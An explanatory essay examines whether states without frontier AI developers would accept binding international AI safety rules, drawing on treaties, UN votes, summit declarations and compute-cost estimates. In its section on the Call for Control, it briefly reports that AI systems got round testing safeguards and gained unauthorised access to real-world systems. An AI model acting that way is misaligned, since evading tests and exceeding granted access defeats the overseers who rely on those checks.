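# Whether smaller states and non-frontier developers would accept binding international AI safety standards

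## Binding AI safety standards and who would be asked to accept them

International AI safety standards are rules between governments on how companies and public bodies develop, test and use AI systems that could cause serious harm. A standard is binding when a state or company has a legal duty to follow it. A declaration or pledge can use the same words without creating that duty. In September 2026, leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was billed as "morally binding". According to *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, the accord specifies neither the standards nor the means of enforcing them.

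Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general models of their time, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. A smaller state is any state without a frontier developer, which includes India, Brazil and Malawi as well as Norway and Singapore. Non-frontier developers are the companies and public laboratories that train, adapt or deploy less capable models. Most proposals for binding rules come from rich countries. For instance, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, in The Brussels Times, reports that members of the European Parliament want an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. Such an agreement would need the consent of many governments that have no frontier developer to regulate.

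### Three kinds of duty

Duties on training would require developers of powerful models to test each new model for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders evaluate it, and perhaps stay below a fixed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical rule, under which developers must test how far a frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looks unmanageable, they must reduce it, and show this with further tests, before large-scale deployment. A state whose companies train no such models could adopt this rule without requiring anyone in the country to do anything.

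Duties on territory would require a government to register large data centres, track advanced AI chips and report serious incidents within its borders. States without a developer would be asked to do this for the sake of verification. In the scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues, the verifier checks that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which means ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. If sixty countries stay off the register, a developer who wants to evade the rules could hide a data centre in any of them. The scheme applies only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not cover a typical university cluster.

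Duties on deployment govern how AI is used, such as by requiring labels on AI-generated content, disclosure when people are dealing with a machine, and an assessment of a system's likely effects before a public agency adopts it. Every state uses AI, so these duties apply to all states. For most smaller states, they are the only duties that would currently create regular work for officials.

### Training-compute thresholds

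Lawmakers have mostly used training-compute thresholds to decide which models training duties cover. A model falls under a rule if the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), exceeds the threshold. The two most widely used legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the EU's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in California's 2025 frontier AI law.

By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of a model's parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the Californian threshold of 10^26. A modern AI chip sustains about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would occupy 3,000 chips for a little over three months. Reaching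 10^26 in the same time would take 30,000 chips. Few smaller states have a company or laboratory that could assemble even the smaller number.

The European threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that lawmakers chose the threshold to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that a provider above the threshold can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate other models itself. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve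 and for adding benchmarks of capability. A government therefore can't tell from today's threshold whether the rules would ever apply to its country.

### The one binding treaty, and how far states have gone with it

As of December 2026, no global treaty on AI safety binds any state. By early autumn, 28 countries had endorsed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and Singapore has proposed a convention, but the call and the proposal are only requests for action. The nearest thing to a precedent is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in September 2024. It is a binding treaty in form, but it is not yet in force, and it covers human rights rather than catastrophic risk.

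Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU declared that they would apply the principles, while Ukraine opted for other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

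That research exclusion removes most of what a duty on AI training would cover. The convention still directs parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research, and Article 16 calls for testing before first use "where appropriate". Its other duties concern deployment and cover transparency and the labelling of generated content, notice to people who interact with a machine, and assessment of risks and impacts. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* describes the convention's wording as largely language of encouragement, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect.

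A state accepts a treaty in five stages (negotiating, signing, ratifying, legislating and complying) and can stop at any of them. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru helped negotiate the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence but have not signed it. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, none of them African. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, many of them very small, such as Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

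Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, signing a treaty obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is how a state consents to be bound, and only the EU had ratified. The EU signed on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament later consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) recorded the ratification on 15 May 2026, twenty months after the signature.

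The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and a three-month waiting period. Even if four more governments had ratified it the day after the October count, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, suggests a procedural and a political reason for the delay in ratifying the convention. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new domestic law. Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties also starts work, with power to interpret the text and build shared expectations of what it requires. The article draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because governments get credit for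 supporting a binding treaty while its mechanisms remain inactive.

Legislating is the fourth stage. The EU declared that it would carry out the convention's duties on private actors through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Few others have such a law, so most states would have to write one or find some other measure.

Parties must report within two years of joining, submit further reports after that, and have an independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money to do its job. Those from outside the Council of Europe must also help to pay for the Conference. The treaty has no court and no penalties, so parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

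Most smaller states cannot join yet. A country that neither belongs to the Council of Europe nor took part in drafting the convention needs an invitation. The Council can issue one only after the convention enters into force, and only with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The absence of countries such as Kenya or Indonesia from the list is therefore not evidence that they refused, because they could not yet have been invited.

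### What the United Nations has set up

The United Nations has near-universal membership, and its members have so far agreed to create an advisory panel and a forum for discussing AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, established both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that ends with a summary written by its co-chairs. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose obligations on states.

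The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Recurring themes included the gap in AI capacity between countries and calls for investment in computing power, data and skills. The next Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs have a mandate to seek "common understandings" on priority areas, which is still a long way from treaty text. The talks on AI and international security are at a similar point. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many of the 2025 conversations were still about agreeing terms and naming concerns.

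### When joining pays

Suppose a binding agreement did exist and a smaller state had to decide whether to join. It is better off inside if what it gains by joining exceeds what it gives up. In one line:

R + T + E > C + F

- R is the harm the state avoids because it, in particular, joins.
- T is what it receives for joining: money, training, access to computing power or models.
- E is the cost of exclusion, meaning what it would lose by staying out, whether markets, chips or standing.
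- C is the compliance cost: the money, staff and time needed to meet the rules and to show that it meets them.
- F is the value of the policy choices it gives up, including choices it might only want later.

No government assigns numbers to these letters, and the terms have no common unit. The formula is useful because it separates considerations that speeches about AI safety tend to merge. A company faces a similar comparison, but instead of deciding whether to ratify a treaty, it decides whether to comply with the law in the places where it operates or leave them.

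R is the term people most often misread. It equals L, the loss a state would suffer from an AI catastrophe, times the amount by which the state's own membership in the agreement lowers p, the probability of a catastrophe, if everyone else's conduct stays the same. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, and a treaty among the countries with frontier developers cuts the probability from 10 per cent to 4. The state gains 60 units whether or not it joins. If its own membership then lowers the probability from 4 per cent to 3.99, R is 0.1.

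For a state with no large-scale AI development, R is close to zero no matter how much its government fears the technology. Fear raises L but doesn't change the difference in p, because the state has no training runs to restrain. Such a government can consistently want American and Chinese developers bound while seeing little reason to bind itself. The Indian Express column argues that India should back the Call for Control because it deploys frontier models widely without building them. That is a good reason for India to want rules for the companies that build them, but it doesn't show what India would gain by accepting duties of its own.

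When R is near zero, the comparison reduces to whether offers and pressure outweigh costs and lost choices (T + E > C + F). Warnings about catastrophic risk then do little to change the answer.

There are exceptions, which depend on the kind of duty. A state that hosts a large data centre for a foreign developer can change p, and its effect grows as more countries join the agreement, because a developer trying to avoid the rules then has fewer places left with cheap power. A state that chips are shipped through is in a similar position. Incident reports from a country that uses AI heavily may reveal a fault that the developer missed. And if a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, as the convention does after five, the government that supplies the last one brings the whole treaty into force, so its R includes the effect of everyone else's duties as well as its own.

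The comparison can also give different results for signing and ratifying. Signing requires little and brings some credit, which counts under E because a government that stays away forgoes it. Ratifying brings C and F in full. The Council of Europe's treaty has 21 signatures and one ratification, from the party that already had most of the necessary law in place. That record fits this account, but it also fits ordinary parliamentary delay, and two years of data on one treaty are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

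## What smaller states have signed, voted for and refused

Smaller states have had no global treaty to accept or reject, so they have shown their views mainly through the declarations they have endorsed, the requests they have made as a group and their votes at the United Nations. The measures they have supported in these ways vary widely, and often other parties would have to carry them out.

### Summit declarations

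At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on severe AI risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed that such risks could come from frontier AI that helps non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The signatories included Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, but not China. Several developing countries have therefore publicly acknowledged the danger for more than two years, but the statement does not legally oblige them to act on it.

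The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first hosted by a developing country. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports 86 signatories to the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. The declaration calls for secure, trustworthy and robust AI and lists voluntary initiatives, many led by industry. Its only statement on the dangers of AI is that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important. It contains no rules on testing, reporting or limits.

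The American signature shows how little the declaration required. A day before it came out, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could sign without changing that position, so signing doesn't show that the other 85 countries favour global rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, drew a similar conclusion from the broad support and called the declaration another round of generic promises. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, was less critical and thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all.

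### What the Group of 77 asked for

The Group of 77 is the main negotiating group of developing countries at the United Nations, and it usually speaks jointly with China. Uruguay presented its position at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The statement by the Group of 77 (2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests:

- permanent support for capacity-building, which would go beyond training courses to strengthen universities, research centres and regulators, and would include technology transfer;
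- voluntary financing arrangements to pay for that support;
- a Dialogue that produces partnerships and technical cooperation as well as discussion;
- closer coordination between the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Dialogue and the UN agencies.

The first two requests are for things that developing countries would receive, and the other two are mostly for the UN to deliver them. The statement accepts that transparency, accountability and human oversight are essential, but calls for "concrete support" so that all countries can put these principles into practice. It does not call for limits on frontier models or for testing before release.

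The Group attached a reservation, asking for full respect for national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and "policy space", which is a government's freedom to choose its own laws, subsidies and development path. The Group didn't object to any safety rule in the statement, so this falls well short of a refusal. In terms of the participation condition, the statement covers what states would receive (T) and give up (F) but not the harm they would avoid by joining (R), as one would expect if R is close to zero.

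A joint statement is also a poor guide to any one member's position, because it includes only what all the members can accept, from those with large AI ambitions to those with hardly any. Uruguay, the Group's spokesman, has signed the Council of Europe's binding convention despite the Group's wish for policy space.

The Group has asked for international rules too. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, Uruguay recalled the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. The word "frameworks" leaves open whether the rules would be binding.

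In consultations in New York in April, the Group of 77 (2026) asked the organisers of the Dialogue to avoid overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are small, and to provide travel support. It wanted more attention to financing, including a Global Fund on AI, and to the energy, water and minerals that data centres consume. It also wanted to discuss how developing countries' ability to build and use AI is affected by "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's usual term for sanctions a state imposes on its own authority. Anyone who proposes a safety treaty to these governments will have to compete with these requests for their attention.

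China has offered smaller states another forum. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and open to any state. A column in The Indian Express says the organisation will match the supply of AI with demand, set standards and promote agreement on global governance. The columnist thinks it could become a place for formal agreements, which would go further than the voluntary texts of most other forums. So far, though, none of the functions listed in the column requires members to test, report or restrict anything. The organisation promises members access to AI and a say over standards, and the founders may have joined mainly for the access.

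### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway led the initiative that comes closest to requesting binding safety rules. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland, came out on 21 September during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. It cites recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and it makes three demands.

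The signatories first ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. Second, they ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Third, they ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

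The statement says companies should do "mandatory" testing, but it doesn't say that the new institution's standards should bind states, and it commits governments only to exploring the idea. Press accounts sometimes make it sound stronger. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), for example, describes it as a call for binding international oversight.

The first signatories were the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. None of the 20 countries has a frontier developer. Eleven are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The 20 include two African countries and none from Latin America, the Caribbean or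 South Asia.

Support then grew. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September, and The Indian Express counted 28 by 1 October. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul (*Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*), but attending the meeting is not the same as endorsing the text. Participants agreed that experts from interested states would study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania's foreign minister offered to share his country's expertise.

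Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Call. India, Japan and the United Kingdom were also missing from the first list of endorsers on 22 September. Only nine of the 27 countries that signed the 2024 Seoul statement were on that list. Chile, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda had all agreed in the Seoul statement that frontier AI could pose severe risks, but they did not join the first group calling for control of it. It would be wrong to count these absences as refusals, because some countries may have endorsed the Call later, and when two Nordic governments circulate a text around a busy UN week, some countries that have no objection to it will not sign in time.

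The Call places very few demands on most of its signatories. Kenya and Moldova have no company that would have to submit a frontier model for testing, and they would gain from the promised access to evaluation. The shared reporting of incidents is the provision most likely to create work for their officials. Signing may have carried a political risk, since the US government has loudly rejected what it calls a "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, and a government that depends on American chips, aid or protection has some reason not to sign. Kenya and South Africa signed anyway, which is slightly better evidence of their attitude than their names on the New Delhi declaration would be.

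A French initiative, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, followed on 9 November. It is also non-binding, and companies can sign it as well as governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the first government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. The companies agreed to some independent testing, to early warnings and to shutting systems down when they go wrong. Governments agreed to work towards a common framework for managing risk and a public collection of risk assessments. The US and Chinese governments again did not sign.

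Four of those governments (Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the Nordic text seven weeks earlier, as had Canada. Repeated endorsements by the same states suggest that those states mean what they sign, but add few countries to the total. By the time of a summit in Barbados later in November, 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call.

### Proposals for a treaty

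Two governments went further at the General Assembly and raised the possibility of an international legal instrument. On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". As Garekar explains, a framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions for later cooperation, like the UN's convention on climate change. President Erdoğan of Türkiye similarly called for a common legal framework.

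Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He wanted testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecommunications and the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear technology. He said any lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake.

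Singapore has far more technical capacity than most smaller states, so its position can't represent theirs. Countries could also join the framework convention it proposed while their duties were still general, and decide later whether to accept detailed rules on testing or data centres. Wide membership would therefore show that states want a place in the negotiations, which many have already said.

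Barbados, a much smaller country, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety with the United Nations in November. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in a few companies. But the summit ended with a call for member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

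The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The count comes from the Bangladeshi foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate and said many of the delegations asked who designs the technology, who benefits and who answers for the harm. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize spoke of better public services but also warned that developing countries could end up depending on rules designed elsewhere. The count therefore includes governments that want more regulation and governments that distrust the likely regulators, and quite a few seem to hold both views.

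### The vote on Russia's resolution

Most UN decisions on AI have passed with little or no opposition, but in November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Russia proposed it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft concerned support for the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to 72news.ru, which dates the vote to 24 November.

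Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets, several of them relying on the state news agency TASS, give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and cites the UN's own press release. The higher number is very probably right. It has the better source, and it brings the total to 183, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms in that session and one fewer than in a vote on trade. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. These comparisons are not proof, since turnout can change from one item to the next (only 165 delegations took part in a vote on an amendment).

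The text won 79 votes, a majority of those cast for or against it but 43 per cent of the 183 delegations that took part. That share would still be under half if the Russian count of abstentions were correct. Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as the will of the majority. After the committee's approval, the full General Assembly was still due to consider the draft in December.

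The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and says that states should protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that it also warns against a monopoly on AI by a few companies and countries and calls for wider access for developing countries. The draft would not create any safety duties. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) names Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters. Mexico also voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

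Opponents mostly objected to the procedure. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said explicitly that its objection was procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions there had begun. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against it.

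Norway's vote against a text supporting the panel and the Dialogue is a good reason not to treat this as a vote on AI safety. Two months earlier, its prime minister had signed a call for UN members to build on existing international mechanisms and consider a new institution, so his government is very unlikely to have opposed the text because it wanted less international oversight of AI.

Russia's sponsorship makes the result much harder to interpret. The General Assembly created both bodies without a vote in August 2025. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Nine months later, a Russian text in support of the same bodies drew 57 votes against. Wider access for developing countries has also had broad support, since Vedomosti notes that 140 countries supported a Chinese resolution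 on AI cooperation in July 2024 that asked for much the same.

Russian officials and media also gave governments reasons to vote that had little to do with the text. Chumakov described the supporters as states that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the initiative in its headline as a contest with the West. Some governments were probably voting for or against Russia, and others may have disliked a text that interfered with work already under way. Nobody proposed the same text under another sponsor, so the two effects can't be separated.

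Zambia's abstention is more informative than most of the votes because its reason had nothing to do with the sponsor. Its delegation said that developing and least developed countries had no secured resources to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. The Group of 77 had raised the same problem in April. If the cost of attending a short annual meeting can make a government abstain, inspections and regular reports will be much harder for it to accept without help.

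### Limits on autonomous weapons

Smaller states have pressed harder for binding rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These efforts concern military AI, but they provide the longest record of how states behave when they want to bind others to limits on AI. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to five, with eight abstentions, to support further work towards such rules, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

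A year later, the talks in Geneva produced much less. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. On 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising it would be binding. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

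Three days after the weapons talks ended, Russia won its vote in New York for a resolution that explicitly excludes military AI. Russia supports a central UN role in AI governance, but evidently not for the uses in which it has most to lose.

For a state that doesn't build autonomous weapons, a ban would restrain potential enemies without hurting its own industry. Supporting a ban is even easier when everyone expects a large military power to block it. Such a state would still give up something, because armed drones are getting cheaper and a small army might want to buy autonomous ones later. The 156 votes are therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the signatures on a summit declaration, but the resolution left every supporter free to buy autonomous weapons.

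The same goes for strict tests of frontier models. Support from states without a developer would make a treaty more legitimate, but it doesn't show that they would open their own data centres to inspectors.

### Whether any smaller state has accepted a costly duty

| Act | States behind it | Legal force | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | None | No one in particular |
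| Resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against | Recommendation | States that build or buy such weapons |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | None | No one in particular |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founders | Intergovernmental body | Members, with no safety duty reported so far |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at first, 28 by 1 October | None | Mostly frontier developers |
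| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders by the Barbados summit | None | Mostly AI companies |
| Russian draft resolution, November 2026 | 79 for, 57 against | Recommendation | UN bodies and member states in general |
| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | Its parties |

A safety duty burdens a smaller state if it is legally binding and requires the state's own officials, companies or data centres to do more than they already do. Only the convention in the last row could create such a duty, and only the EU has ratified it. Norway chose the stricter of the two options for private companies, but this requires nothing of Norway until it ratifies the convention and the convention enters into force.

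The main exception is a regional law, the EU's AI Act, which binds all 27 member states even though none has a frontier developer. They have to appoint authorities to enforce it, and many of its rules on the use of AI apply to their own firms and public agencies. So states without a frontier developer can accept binding AI rules that burden them. But these states did so inside a union that already had common courts, a shared budget and a market that foreign developers don't want to lose. Kenya and Indonesia would have none of these advantages in a global treaty. Even under the AI Act, the heaviest duties on the most capable models fall mainly on American companies.

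Outside the EU, none of these acts placed a burdensome AI safety duty on a smaller state. Clear refusals are also rare. Paraguay voted against both the panel's members and the Russian draft, five countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention have not signed it, and India was not among the first to endorse the Call, in large part because of its own AI ambitions. None of these countries has been offered a binding safety rule for frontier AI that it could refuse.

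The record is equally consistent with states that would accept fair terms and states that would drop out once the burdens became clear. Two developments could begin to show which is true. A signatory outside the EU, such as Norway or Uruguay, could ratify the convention. The experts following up the Call for Control could also turn its request for shared incident reports into a legal duty and ask the signatories to accept it first.

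## How binding rules could limit later policy choices

A government that would lose nothing under a binding rule today may still refuse it, because the rule could stop the country from doing something it will want to do in ten years. The Group of 77's reservation about "policy space" expresses this worry, which the participation condition represents as F. F depends on how likely the country is to do what the rule restricts, and on how much the restriction would then harm it. Malawi is very unlikely to train a frontier-scale model in the next decade, so its F would be close to zero even under a harsh rule on training. India and Brazil can't assume that such a rule would affect them so little.

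The objection runs in four steps:

1. States with frontier developers set a training-compute threshold that only a few companies can reach.
2. Chips get cheaper, so reaching the threshold costs less each year.
3. Companies and public laboratories in other countries reach it.
4. The rule now binds them, while the leaders built their early models before it existed and already have the customers and the profits.

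This is meaningfully unfair only if the leaders gained from something the rule denies to others. Economists have debated a very similar claim in trade policy for more than twenty years.

### The ladder argument

The German economist Friedrich List accused nineteenth-century Britain of trying to "kick away the ladder" by preaching free trade after it had grown rich behind tariffs. Ha-Joon Chang revived the phrase in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), which argued that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to build their industries. By his account, Britain promoted its manufacturers from 1721 until about 1860, and the United States was the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907 and the Netherlands had none between 1869 and 1912, so their firms could freely copy foreign inventions.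 Once rich, these countries pressed poorer ones to adopt free trade and strong patents. Chang wanted the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rewritten to give developing countries more freedom to use tariffs and subsidies.

Gordon LaForge makes a similar case about AI in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024). He thinks pausing development, or building an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would entrench large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere. Of the 109 most important machine learning models he cites, 101 came from the United States, Western Europe or China.

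The economist Douglas Irwin (2004) reviewed Chang's book and rejected both its history and its complaint about present rules. He wrote that Chang showed protection and growth happening together, but not that one caused the other. The United States also had high literacy, secure property and a large internal market, and may have grown in spite of its tariffs. Irwin also objected that Chang studied only countries that succeeded, which is like studying smoking only among people who lived to an old age. He thought trade law left governments more room than Chang admitted, since Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets developing countries promote selected industries. In his view, many of them had stopped doing so because the results were poor. A review of a later book by Chang in The New York Review of Books questioned confident explanations on either side, citing a survey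 that had found 145 factors associated with growth, most of which failed to hold up.

Irwin's point about causation is also the right test for AI rules. The leading developers released their early models without any legal duty to test them, but that is probably not why they lead. They had more chips, money and skilled researchers than anyone else. The ladder argument is therefore weak against a duty to test, which would burden latecomers without taking away whatever made the leaders successful. It is strong against caps on compute, such as a ban on large training runs, because training at ever larger scale is a big part of how the leaders got ahead.

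### What it costs to reach a threshold

A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 each. This estimate covers one successful training run and excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

India's public programme, the IndiaAI Mission, rents chips to companies, researchers and government bodies at subsidised prices. By July 2026 it had allocated 9.3 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI, according to Sweta Kumari in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. At the same rate, that comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. In theory, this is enough to train a model above the European threshold, even though India has no frontier developer.

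The result depends heavily on which chips are used and how efficiently. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give an Nvidia H100 chip's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format, so the rate used here is about 40 per cent of the peak. At 30 per cent, India's hours would yield just under 10^25 FLOP. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) notes that the programme also has chips from Intel, AMD, AWS and Google, and any that are slower than an H100 would lower the total further. But Scher and colleagues assume that a developer could use a faster 8-bit format at half its peak speed, in which case 10^25 FLOP would take only 2.8 million chip-hours.

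The price of $2 an hour is probably a little high for India. Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* reported in July 2025 that the subsidised price of an H100 was 92 rupees an hour, a little over a dollar. Veda.ng relays press reports that the Indian company Sarvam would get 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of 2.47 billion rupees before subsidy. If Sarvam had them around the clock, that is about 138 rupees an hour for each H100, or roughly a dollar and a half.

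India's government spread its 9.3 million hours over 237 projects, so the average project got about 39,000 hours, enough for a training run of roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Of the 190 projects in March, 78 were with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and small firms, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Akshita Singh found in *India's AI compute race* that many Indian start-ups adapt existing open models instead of training their own.

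The Sarvam deal could matter more than the average. If the press reports are correct, it provides about 18 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at the same rate. That is nearly twice the official total for all the projects, so either the total leaves out such deals or the reports are wrong.

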